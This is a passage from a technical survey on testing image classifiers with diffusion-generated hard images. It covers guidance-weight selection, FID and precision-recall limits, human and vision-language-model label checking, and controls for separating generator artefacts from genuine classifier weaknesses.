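The fall from 41.3% to 15.9% has two possible explanations. The CLIP term may have removed images that no longer showed their class and that the classifier had correctly rejected. If this were the whole explanation, about 60% of the failures without the term would have been mislabeled. Or the term may have pulled the images back to typical views, which match the class name well and are easy for the classifier. For example, a bus on its side probably matches the words "school bus" less well than an upright one.

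RiskyDiff's formula makes the second explanation plausible. It gives the combined gradient a fixed length, so a stronger CLIP term leaves less of that length for raising the loss. If the CLIP part is twice as long as the loss part and at right angles to it, the push toward higher loss is 45% as strong as it would be without the CLIP term. A scale of 10 then raises the loss only about as strongly as a scale of 4.5 would without that term, and in the first sweep a scale of 5 gave an error rate of only 21.4%.

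Each explanation may hold at a different guidance strength. Up to $\lambda = 0.0001$, Yu and colleagues saw images match their classes better while the error rate barely changed, so a weak CLIP term seems to repair images without making them much easier to classify. Between $\lambda = 0.0001$ and $0.1$, the error rate fell by 24 points and FID by only 0.3, which may mean that the term was mostly making the images easier. FID is too insensitive in these experiments to settle the question.

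A direct test would compare two sets of images with the same error rate of about 16%, one made with a strong CLIP term and the other with a weak term and a lower guidance scale. If people recognise the intended class equally often in the failures from both sets, the strong term offers no advantage over lowering the guidance scale.

### A rule for choosing the weight

Hayden and colleagues choose a weight for Longtail Guidance by comparing guided images with unguided ones. The guidance should lower the classifier's probability for the correct class, while keeping it well above zero, and raise the hardness score. On ImageNet classes, they could cut the probability to a third of its baseline value and more than double the score. They report that a single weight worked across classes, datasets and rounds of training.

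Their sweep on Pets measured the accuracy of a classifier after training on the generated images:

| Guidance weight | Accuracy with energy | Accuracy with entropy | Accuracy with the Epistemic Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 81.6% | 78.5% |
| 50 | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| 200 | 76.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |

The best weight depends on the score, so a tester who switches scores needs a new sweep. With 3,669 validation images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. For entropy, the difference between weights 10 and 50 is therefore too small to interpret, but the decline at 200 is clear. The researchers used the best result for each score as the Pets result in their main comparison, so they seem to have tuned the weight on the same images they used to report accuracy.

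Hayden and colleagues say that images made under their rule remain in-distribution, but the rule can't establish this because the correct-class probability comes from the classifier under test. The classifier might give 0.3 to a clear rear view of a bus, to something halfway between a bus and a lorry, and to a bus with an unnatural texture. An average of 0.3 could also come from a third of the images getting 0.9 and the rest almost nothing. Applying the rule to each image separately would avoid this, but would discard the confident mistakes that are often the most informative.

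A higher hardness score doesn't show that an image is in-distribution. In *GOOD*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately make out-of-distribution images by raising a classifier's energy, one of the scores that Hayden and colleagues use. Like Hayden and colleagues, they start from a prompt that names the class. As they increased the step size from 0.1 to 2 and then 5, the images moved further from the class in style and content, and their energies moved further from those of real validation images.

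Hayden and colleagues also cite the accuracy gains from training on the images, but implausible images can improve accuracy too. In their comparison, Cutout, which blanks out squares in the training photographs, raised accuracy on Pets from 6.8% to 38.7%.

### What FID, precision and recall measure

The remaining evidence compares generated and real images as sets. FID does this by passing every image through the Inception-v3 classifier and recording 2,048 features. It then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features for real images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

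$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that matches them, except that 5% of its images centre on 3 instead of 0, has an FID of about 0.06. A generator whose images all lie well within the real range, with mean 0 but a standard deviation of 0.7, has an FID of 0.09. FID therefore gives the better (lower) score to the set with the outliers, even though those outliers would mislead a tester looking for failures.

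Something similar happens with real generators. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found two versions of a face generator with almost equal FID, although one made good images and nearly all of the other's images were broken. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that FID against ImageNet could get worse as the quality of individual images improved.

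Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measure quality and variety separately. They draw a ball around each real image's features, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, usually with $k = 3$. Precision, which measures realism, is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall, which measures variety, is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. In Lee and Pak's experiments on ImageNet, FID followed recall more closely ($R^2$ of 0.95) than precision (0.69).

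These measures can also be misleading. Suppose a single feature places four real images at 1, 2, 3 and 10, and $k = 1$. The ball around 10 has a radius of 7, so a generated image at 5 counts as realistic even though the nearest real image is 2 away, while one at −0.5 does not count even though it is 1.5 away from a real image. Scattered generated images also have large balls, so a few of them can inflate recall, as *Rarity Score* (2022) points out, and strong guidance may well produce such images. Precision can undercount realistic images of rare views, since an overturned bus may lie outside every ball if all the real buses are upright. *Position* (2025) found that every measure of realism and variety it tested failed many of its sanity checks.

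Hayden and colleagues found that generated images of a class were closer to real images of that class than real images of different classes were to each other, as measured by FID, precision and recall. This is a weak test, because buses with melted wheels would probably still resemble real buses more than real dogs do. A stricter test would split the real photographs of one class in half and check whether the guided images are as close to one half as the other half is. The unguided baseline should get the same test, to show how much of any difference comes from the guidance.

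*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) compares FID only between sets of equal size, because small sets give values that are too high. Researchers usually calculate FID from 50,000 images, but Pets has only about 100 training photographs per breed. That is far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features, so precision is likely to be more useful for a single class.

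### When the class becomes fixed

A tester can also vary the weight during sampling. NatADiff, for example, applies the classifier's gradient only after about 30% of the noise schedule has passed. Whether this keeps the label correct depends on when the image's class becomes fixed.

Khilar measured this for a model that generates images of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. He paused 320 images at 12 noise levels, finished each one 12 times with different random noise, and counted the resulting classes. A typical image's broad category, vehicle or animal, became fixed at a noise level of about 2.4, and its exact class at about 1.1. These levels correspond to cumulative signal levels $\alpha_t$ of about 0.15 and 0.45.

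At those two points, a RiskyDiff push moves the clean-image estimate by 2.2 and 0.8 times the guidance scale, compared with 0.04 times near the end of sampling. The strongest pushes come while a model like Khilar's could still switch to another class, which may help explain why images made at high scales stop showing the intended class. However, his model generated 32 by 32 pixel images without a prompt. A prompted model probably favours the intended class from the start, so the exact levels won't apply to it.

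Delaying the guidance until the class is settled could miss failures caused by unusual views, because the viewpoint may settle first. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that a generator fixes different attributes at different noise levels, sometimes within narrow windows. *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) describes a way to check the timing, which is to run two linked copies of a generation, separate them at a chosen step, and compare the coarse layout and fine detail of the finished images.

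Delaying the guidance doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its intended label either. In a toy problem with six classes, Khilar steered the class proportions during only part of the generation process. At one split point, steering only during the noisier part achieved 79% of the effect of steering throughout, and steering only during the cleaner part still achieved 43%.

### Running a sweep

A tester can combine these checks as follows:

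1. **Generate the baseline.** Choose a prompt and about 100 starting noises per class, and generate the images without guidance.
2. **Try widely spaced weights.** Use the same starting noises and roughly triple the weight each time, until the images obviously break. Repeat this for each hardness score.
3. **Record the classifier's output.** Note the error rate and the full spread of correct-class probabilities and hardness scores. If the hardness scores are far above those of any real photograph of the class, the images may have left the distribution.
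4. **Measure precision within the class.** Compare the guided images, the unguided images and a held-out set of real photographs with the same reference photographs, using sets of equal size.
5. **Have people check a random sample of failures at each weight.** They should judge the label and the plausibility of each image without knowing its weight. With 100 failures, an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points.
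6. **Calculate the useful yield.** Multiply the error rate by the share of failures that pass the check. Choose the lowest weight above which this number stops clearly rising.
7. **Generate the final set from new starting noises.** This avoids choosing a weight that happened to suit the first set.

It also helps to keep failures from several guidance weights and record the lowest weight at which each starting noise produced one. A failure that appears at a low weight is closer to what the generator produces without guidance, and less likely to be an artefact of it.

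## Checking that the label is still right

A photograph in a test set has a label recorded by someone who looked at it, but a generated image has only an intended class, which comes from the prompt. If the classifier gives a different answer, either the classifier is wrong or the steering has changed the object. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer to a test.

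A few wrong labels can account for many of the apparent failures. Suppose 2% of the images generated as school buses show something else, and the classifier correctly rejects all of them. If it also misclassifies 3% of the images that do show buses, about 40% of the apparent failures are correct answers to mislabelled images. A random sample of all the generated images would show only about 2% of the labels to be wrong, so the tester has to check the failures themselves.

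### Validity, label preservation and realism

An image is valid if people can confidently place it in one of the task's classes, and it preserves its label if that class is the intended one. It is realistic if it looks like something a camera could have taken. An image can fail on any one of these counts while looking fine on the others:

- **Wrong label only.** Riccio and Tonella show a generated house number with the intended label 5. It looks like an ordinary house number, but people read it as a 1.
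- **Unrealistic only.** A handwritten 5 on a speckled grey background is still plainly a 5, although the digits in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, all have black backgrounds.
- **Invalid only.** A sharp photograph of a doorbell is invalid for a classifier of house numbers. Asking whether it kept its label makes no sense, so researchers usually report label preservation as a share of the valid images.

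An image that passes all three checks can still mislead testers if it contains an artefact that people don't notice, so testers need other tests as well.

### What people saw in the failures

Riccio and Tonella ran the first study to compare several kinds of test generator on both validity and label preservation. They compared five. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing image, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change values inside a learned image generator, and DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing and moves its control points. The intended class was the digit 5 for handwritten digits and house numbers, and pizza for ImageNet. Each test generator produced 100 failures for handwritten digits and 100 for house numbers, and all except DeepJanus produced 20 each for ImageNet.

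The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people classified each image, and the researchers discarded an image if the two disagreed about whether it was valid. The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of images that were valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
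|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

A count of failures can be very misleading, as Sinvad's images of house numbers show. The raters agreed on 74 of the 100 images and judged 67 of them valid, but only about six still showed a 5. Almost all the rest were clear pictures of some other digit, which the classifier may well have read correctly.

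Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly because it doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. Feature Perturbations does, and it kept 46% of its house-number labels. Raters may also have misread some of the house-number images, which are only 32 pixels wide. DLFuzz lost half its labels on these images even though it changed the pixels only slightly. The study didn't test raters on unaltered house numbers, so it doesn't show how often people misread those. But misreading alone is unlikely to explain why Sinvad kept 9% of its labels while DeepXplore kept 79%.

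### Why automated validators miss these errors

Checking images by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs to do it. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each trains a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images, then uses it to compress and rebuild each generated image. A poor reconstruction suggests the image is unlike the training data. DAIV sets its cut-off by comparing the training images with a second dataset of unrelated pictures, while SelfOracle sets it from the share of ordinary images the tester is willing to reject by mistake.

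The two programs matched human judgments of validity 78% of the time on average. On ImageNet they matched 87% of the time, but by accepting every image. The raters agreed on ten Sinvad images and judged four of them invalid, and both programs accepted all four. Riccio and Tonella describe such images as incoherent patches of unrelated elements. Although the whole picture showed nothing, the autoencoder could rebuild it because each small patch resembled something in ImageNet.

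The programs made the opposite mistake on handwritten digits from DeepXplore. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 images that people found valid and accepted all 18 that people found invalid. The valid digits often had backgrounds that were not fully black, and the autoencoder had not been trained on such backgrounds. Some of the invalid images were almost entirely black or white, and the autoencoder can presumably rebuild a nearly black image easily.

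Even a perfect validator of this kind wouldn't solve the oracle problem. The house number that people read as a 1 is a valid house number, so a validator should accept it, but someone or something still has to compare the digit with the intended label.

### How many diffusion failures survive checking

Maryam and colleagues extended this work to diffusion models in 2024. They compared a variational autoencoder, a GAN and Stable Diffusion, using the same evolutionary search for all three, and 364 people checked the results. The table covers the Stable Diffusion images made with the larger search step.

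| Intended class | Failures found | Judged valid | Valid with the right label | Share of failures that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |
| Teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 classes | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |

Nearly all the losses among teddy bear images happened because people did not confirm the label. They recognised something in 82 of the 87 images, but did not confirm a teddy bear in 36 of those. Most of the losses among handwritten digits came earlier, when 52 of the 87 images did not get a clear verdict of "valid". These 52 include images on which the two raters disagreed, so some may have been readable digits.

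The GAN and the autoencoder did worse than Stable Diffusion on the photographic classes. For teddy bears, the GAN produced 23 usable images and the autoencoder 9. On handwritten digits, Stable Diffusion did worst, with 12 usable images compared with 42 from the GAN and 36 from the autoencoder. So a generator that suits one task may be a poor choice for another.

A smaller search step did not reliably protect the label. For teddy bears, it left 39 usable images out of 86 failures, compared with 46 out of 87 for the larger step, a difference that could be due to chance. For house numbers it helped a lot, leaving 15 usable images out of 66 failures instead of 4 out of 95. The researchers found no clear evidence across all the generators that larger steps harm labels, but the house-number result is a good reason to check each task separately.

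These rates don't carry over to gradient guidance. The search made random changes to the starting noise and tested older classifiers, such as VGG19. It also used a classifier-free guidance scale of 1.4 while changing the images, far below the common default of 7.5, so the prompt only weakly controlled the class. Gradients might keep the intended class more often, because they can find small changes that random search misses, or less often, because they push directly against that class. HyNeA, which uses gradients, kept the intended class more often than evolutionary search did in the ratings collected by Weissl and colleagues, but it penalises every changed pixel. Longtail Guidance has no such penalty, so its rate could be quite different.

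### A protocol for human raters

The raters should not know the intended class, the classifier's answer or the guidance weight, because any of these could influence a doubtful judgement. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, a 2026 paper on how models respond to missing or unrelated images, gives a good example of blind rating. Two annotators worked through the responses in different orders, without knowing which system had produced each one, and the researchers froze the labels before revealing the systems.

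When asked what an image shows, raters should choose from a list that includes the intended class, the classifier's answer, several similar classes, "another object" and "no recognisable object". Maryam and colleagues' 2024 survey for ImageNet listed the intended class, the classifier's eight most common answers, and the last two options. A yes-or-no question such as "Is there a pizza in this picture?" leads people to look for a pizza. It also doesn't reveal when a picture shows two of the task's classes, so raters should be able to select more than one.

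**Attention checks.** Each survey should include an image that nobody could misread, and the tester should discard responses that get it wrong. This can remove a lot of data. In one of their surveys, Weissl and colleagues could use only 71.6% of the responses.

**Comparison images.** The tester should mix unguided images and real photographs of the same classes in with the failures. Suppose raters recognise the intended class in 96% of the real photographs, 90% of the unguided images and 75% of the guided failures. Of the 25-point shortfall on the guided failures, about 4 points come from the raters or the difficulty of the task, 6 from the generator, and 15 from the steering and from selecting only failures. To separate the last two, the tester can also include guided images that the classifier got right.

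**Disagreements.** Discarding disputed images makes the results look better than they are, because strange images cause the most disputes. Riccio and Tonella's raters agreed on 10 of Sinvad's 20 ImageNet images and found 6 of those valid, which is 60% if the disputed images are discarded but 30% of all 20. A third rater can settle disputes. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) used one in *VLTest*, a method for testing vision-language models, and counted an image as rejected if no two of the three raters agreed.

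The tester should also report how far agreement exceeds chance. Cohen's kappa measures this for two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater calls 90% of images valid, they will agree on 82% by chance alone. Observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5.

**Sample size.** For a share $p$ estimated from $n$ randomly chosen failures, the 95% margin of error is approximately

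$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If 80% of labels are right, estimating that share to within 5 points requires 246 images. Two raters spending 15 seconds each per image would need about two hours in total. The formula is unreliable for small samples, which need an exact method such as the Clopper–Pearson interval. Baresi and colleagues checked road scenes and reported that 84.6% of images kept their pedestrians. This appears to be 11 out of 13 images, which gives an exact interval of about 55% to 98%.

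Checking a sample of the labels gives an estimate of how many are right overall, but doesn't show which of the unchecked ones are right. If a tester wants to use particular images as evidence of a weakness, people should check each of those images' labels.

### Vision-language models as label checkers

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, can check thousands of images cheaply. Unlike the reconstruction programs, it can also name the object. *DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) compared three such models with older validators and with a network trained on human judgments. The table shows how often each matched human judgments of whether a failure was valid.

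| Validator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on human verdicts | 98% | 86% | 96% |
| DAIV | 68% | 70% | 95% |
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 94% |
| LLaVA | 67% | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 68% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 75% | 92% |

GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than DAIV on ImageNet, but the comparison makes DAIV look better than it is. Most of the ImageNet failures were valid, so a program can score well by accepting nearly everything. In a separate test on Sinvad's ImageNet images, DAIV, LLaVA and the trained network all scored 77.3%, probably because all three accepted every image, while GPT-5.1 scored 70.5%. On DLFuzz's handwritten digits, GPT-5.1 agreed with people on only 26.3% of the images. People had found practically all of these digits valid, so GPT-5.1 must have rejected most of them.

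The trained network needs few labels. Training it on a tenth of the data, at most 34 images before augmentation for ImageNet, lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. But all the ImageNet images had pizza as their intended class, so the network may not work for other objects. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) instead reduces labelling effort by choosing which images people should label next, and reaches 97% average accuracy. Like the reconstruction programs, both methods check whether an image is valid but not whether its intended label is right.

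Other studies have tested whether models can recognise what an image shows. In *EquiSteer* (2026), GPT-4o and two people labelled the same 600 generated images of people, with "uncertain" as an option. GPT-4o agreed with the people at least 97.8% of the time on gender and eyeglasses. On a five-way choice of race, it agreed with one rater about 95% of the time, but the two people agreed with each other only about 79% of the time. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the other rater at most about 84% of the time, so the 95% partly reflects how one person judged race. CLIP agreed with people on race for only 50–55% of the images, so it is a poor choice for checking fine distinctions. None of these images had been steered to fool a classifier, and agreement could be lower on images that were.

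VLTest gives its checker more information, including the original image and its correct answer alongside the altered image. The checker classifies the answer as preserved, changed or impossible to give, or it abstains. It receives the tested model's output only afterwards. Of 148,314 apparent failures, the checker confirmed 81.7% and rejected 14.8% because the correct answer had changed. People who reviewed samples of the confirmed failures agreed with about 89–95% of them, depending on the task. The remaining errors included changed answers that the checker had missed.

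That arrangement needs a correctly labelled starting image. A tester using gradient guidance can get one by generating an image from the same noise without guidance and having a person confirm its label. But showing the checker the intended answer may bias it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that vision-language models often make little use of the image when they compare written answers. It is safer to ask the checker to name the object before giving it any class names.

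Models can also mistake damaged objects for intact ones. *DifFRACT* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether objects in altered diffusion images were intact and what colour they were. The model agreed with the human annotator on 88% of the images, but it found a smaller difference than the annotator did in how often the alterations destroyed the object. A checker that misses damage would make strong guidance look safer than it is.

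### When the checker shares the mistake

A checker may share a weakness with the classifier under test. If both mistake an overturned bus for a snowplough, the checker will report that the label changed, and the tester will discard a real failure. Testers are most likely to miss the most widespread weaknesses this way. Duan and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing a checker from a different model family than any of the models they tested. Two of the tested models use the same type of vision encoder (the part that turns an image into numbers), so the researchers avoided that type in a separate image filter.

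A checker may also make the same mistake as the generator. If a generator draws a waffle when the prompt asks for a waffle iron, CLIP may accept the picture, since Augustin and colleagues found that CLIP confuses the two. The risk is greater when the checker has already influenced the images. RiskyDiff rewards images that CLIP matches with the class name, so a later match by CLIP is weak evidence that the label is right.

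Using several models to check the label helps less than it seems to. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites Kohli's finding that a panel of nine language models gave only about as much independent information as two. That result is for text, but vision-language models probably share many errors too, because they often learn from similar data.

A tester can measure the checker's errors by having people label a random sample of the failures. Let $t$ be the share of correctly labelled images that the checker accepts, $f$ the share of wrongly labelled images that it accepts, and $a$ the share of all failures that it accepts. The share of failures with the right label is then

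$$p = \frac{a - f}{t - f}.$$

If the checker accepts 95% of the correctly labelled images, 20% of the wrongly labelled ones and 65% overall, the true share of correctly labelled images is $(0.65-0.20)/(0.95-0.20) = 60\%$. About 12% of the images it accepts have the wrong label. If shared mistakes raise $f$, the fraction of wrongly labelled images it accepts, to 50% and the true share stays at 60%, about 26% of accepted images have the wrong label.

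The sample has to come from the same classifier, generator and guidance weight as the images being checked, since $t$ and $f$ can change with any of them. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, for example, both model judges overreported errors, more for some systems than for others, and ranked the systems differently than the human annotators did. A checker whose errors vary with the guidance weight could likewise lead a tester to choose the wrong weight.

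## Telling generator artefacts from real weaknesses

Suppose people agree that a generated image shows a school bus, but the classifier labels it "snowplough". The classifier is wrong, but the cause may never occur in real photographs. Steering the generator towards hard images may have added a pattern that no camera would record, or the generator's decoder may have left a texture that causes the error. To identify the cause, a tester changes one possible cause at a time and checks whether the error rate changes.

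| Possible cause | Typical sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial signal from the classifier's gradient | Guided and unguided images look the same, but the answer changes | Slight noise, other classifiers |
| Decoder texture | Real photographs get harder after encoding and decoding | Re-encoded real photographs |
| General gap between synthetic and real images | Unguided images cause extra errors too | Unguided baseline |
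| The generator's wrong or stereotyped idea of a class | One oddity recurs across images from one generator | A second generator |
| Editing damage | Something outside the intended edit changes | A matched edit, a stronger classifier |

### Splitting the error rate

Together with real photographs, an unguided baseline from the same generator and prompt splits the error rate on guided images into three parts:

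$$e_{\text{guided}} = \underbrace{e_{\text{real}}}_{\text{ordinary error}} + \underbrace{(e_{\text{unguided}} - e_{\text{real}})}_{\text{synthetic-image gap}} + \underbrace{(e_{\text{guided}} - e_{\text{unguided}})}_{\text{effect of guidance}}$$

Each $e$ is an error rate on images whose labels people have confirmed. In an invented example, a tester collects four sets of 400 school bus images:

| Images | Error rate | Increase |
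|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 8% | |
| The same photographs, encoded and decoded | 10% | 2 points |
| Unguided generated images | 14% | 4 points |
| Guided generated images | 40% | 26 points |

Ordinary error accounts for 8 of the 40 points, the synthetic-image gap for 6 and guidance for 26. Of the 6 points in the gap, 2 come from the decoder and 4 from other differences between the generated and photographed buses.

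If each guided image has an unguided partner generated from the same starting noise, the tester can also see which failures the guidance produced. Suppose that in 400 pairs, the classifier gets both images wrong in 50, only the guided one wrong in 110, and only the unguided one wrong in 6. The effect of guidance is $(110-6)/400 = 26$ percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5. The 110 pairs are the best to examine, because the tester can compare a success with a failure. In the 50 pairs where both images fail, something besides the guidance was already enough to cause an error.

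Collins and colleagues did not subtract such errors from NatADiff's success rates because they considered this infeasible for images made from scratch. But they reported accuracy on unguided images, which is enough to correct the group totals. ResNet-50 misclassified 26.9% of the unguided images and 99.5% of those made by steering the generator toward classes similar to the true one, so guidance added about 73 percentage points.

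The synthetic-image gap can also be negative, as it was for RiskyDiff at its weakest guidance setting. Generators tend to draw easy views, which can hide the harm from unnatural textures. A gap near zero is therefore reassuring only if the real photographs show similarly easy views.

### Adversarial signal carried in by the gradient

An adversarial signal usually depends on exact pixel values, so cropping the image, rotating it a little or adding slight noise often removes the signal. None of these changes alters a property of the scene itself, such as a bus being overturned.

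The tester should add the same noise to the unguided images, since noise also causes errors. Suppose the noise lowers the error rate on the guided buses from 40% to 31% and raises it on the unguided ones from 14% to 16%. The effect of guidance falls from 26 points to 15, so about 11 points depended on something the noise disrupts. A suitable noise level lowers the classifier's accuracy on real photographs by only a point or two.

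Some of the fragile failures may still be real weaknesses. If the classifier only narrowly misclassifies an unusual bus, slight noise can make it correct, just as it could with a photograph.

An adversarial signal can also survive the test, especially if the tester re-encodes the guided images instead of adding noise. *AEROBLADE* (2024) detects images from latent diffusion models by measuring how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs them. The method works because an autoencoder changes an image from its own decoder less than it changes a photograph. Re-encoding with the generator's own autoencoder may therefore leave the signal almost intact, so a different autoencoder makes a better test.

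Another option is to test the images on a network trained to resist perturbations. Collins and colleagues tried such a ResNet-50 on images made against an ordinary ResNet-50. It correctly classified 71.6% of unguided images, 61.3% of images from plain classifier guidance and 34.7% of NatADiff's images. The last drop is too large for a fragile pattern alone to explain. However, NatADiff's prompts include two classes, so some of the images may have ambiguous labels.

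### Decoder texture

A latent diffusion model's decoder reconstructs images from a much smaller code and gets some of the fine detail wrong. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) measures how much these errors affect classifiers. The researchers passed a subset of ImageNet through the autoencoders of three generators, trained classifiers on the reconstructed images and tested them on unaltered photographs. They also tested the classifiers on versions of the photographs that kept only fine detail or only coarse structure.

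| Accuracy on | Original training images | Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | SDXL autoencoder | Flux autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | 73.0% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| Fine detail only | 51.6% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| Coarse structure only | 64.5% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.4% |

Accuracy fell by about 14 points on fine detail and by less than 2 on coarse structure. No images were generated, so the autoencoders alone caused these drops. The newer autoencoders did no better than the oldest one.

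A tester faces the reverse situation, in which a classifier trained on photographs must classify decoded images. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) reports such a test. The researchers passed 1,000 chest X-rays from two collections through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and gave the decoded images to a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. They measured AUC, the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it. In one collection, AUC fell from 0.766 to 0.728 for lung lesions and rose slightly, from 0.877 to 0.881, for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

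The rise may be chance, but the overall pattern is plausible, since a lesion can be small and an effusion is often large. A tester should therefore measure the effect of re-encoding real photographs separately for each class, because an average over all classes could hide a large effect on the few that depend on fine texture.

### The generator's own idea of a class

Some artefacts are visible, but people accept the images because the object is still recognisable. A generator might draw every school bus with the same rounded front, or give its overturned buses wheels of different sizes. If the classifier fails on these images, the weakness may matter only for buses drawn by that generator.

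In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) looked for mistakes by the generator instead of the classifier. They found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 left out the cat in 97% of images for "a photo of a cat fighting fish", because it treated "fighting fish" as a kind of fish. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two other generators did not make this mistake. The researchers also found regions of starting noise that produced distorted images, even though the noise passed statistical tests for being ordinary. A search that changes the starting noise to confuse a classifier could easily end up in such a region.

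To check whether a suspected failure is an artefact, the tester can describe it in words, such as "a school bus on its side", and use a second generator to make images of it, along with upright buses as a baseline. If the classifier again does much worse on the overturned buses, artefacts of the first generator are an unlikely explanation. If it does well on them, the tester should check that the second generator's images show buses on their sides before dismissing the failure.

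The two generators should differ as much as possible. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five networks to tell human art from the output of older latent diffusion models. When tested on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a different architecture, the networks mistook many for human work, though they still recognised most human art. The newer model therefore leaves different or fainter traces.

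Even so, two diffusion models can leave some of the same traces in their images. Thakur and colleagues describe a detection method, DIRE, that works on images from diffusion models that were not used to train it. Two generators trained on similar web images may also have learned the same stereotypes. Testing with a second generator is therefore better for exposing a peculiarity of the first than for proving that a failure is real.

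### Editing damage and the matched edit

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change only that feature of an image, but an editing model may change other things as well. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with chest X-rays in *RadEdit*.

One of their tests concerns pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the condition. Exposing this shortcut requires X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax. Only about 1% of the images in their dataset were like this, and the real test set had just 16.

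The editing model had also learned to associate pneumothorax with drains. When the researchers used an earlier method, LANCE, to remove the pneumothorax, it also removed the drain and reduced the contrast. A classifier that relied on drains would have classified the edited image correctly, so the edit would have hidden the weakness. Another method, DiffEdit, edits only inside a mask it predicts automatically. Its masks often included the drain and missed parts of the pneumothorax, and its edits could leave sharp artefacts along the mask's edge.

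RadEdit uses two masks. The edit mask $m_{\text{edit}}$ marks what should change, and the keep mask $m_{\text{keep}}$ marks what must stay the same. The method first adds noise to the original X-ray and stores the noisy code $\hat z_t$ for each step. It then denoises the image with a prompt that describes a normal X-ray, combining two noise predictions at every step:

$$\epsilon = m_{\text{edit}} \odot \epsilon_{\text{prompt}} + (1-m_{\text{edit}}) \odot \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}},$$

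where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The prompt therefore acts only inside the edit mask. After computing the next code, the method restores the protected area from the stored codes:

$$z_{t-1} \leftarrow m_{\text{keep}} \odot \hat z_{t-1} + (1-m_{\text{keep}}) \odot z_{t-1}.$$

For the pneumothorax test, the edit mask covers the pneumothorax and the keep mask covers the drain. The area outside both masks can change slightly, which avoids a visible edge.

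To check that editing damage was not causing the errors, the researchers gave the same images to a second classifier with better training data. They also ran a similar test for COVID-19. The first classifier's training data had positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so the classifier could tell them apart by features such as the markers on the film. The second classifier's training data had positive and negative X-rays from the same source.

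| Task | Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | First | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Better trained | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19 | First | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Better trained | 74.4% | 76.0% |

If the edits had ruined the images or left the disease visible, the better-trained classifiers should have failed too. The COVID-19 result is especially clear because the second classifier did about equally well on both sets. For pneumothorax, a 12-point drop remains, which Pérez-García and colleagues attribute to some continued reliance on drains, but slight damage from the editing can't be ruled out from the table.

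The same control gave weaker results for networks that trace the outline of the lungs. When the researchers added pacemakers to healthy X-rays, the overlap between the traced and true outlines fell by 12.4 points for a network trained on mostly healthy patients and by 8.2 points for one trained on varied patients. Most of the drop therefore occurred in both networks and could come from a shared weakness or from the editing. A measure of the distance between outlines separated the networks better, worsening by 43.7 for the first and 17.9 for the second.

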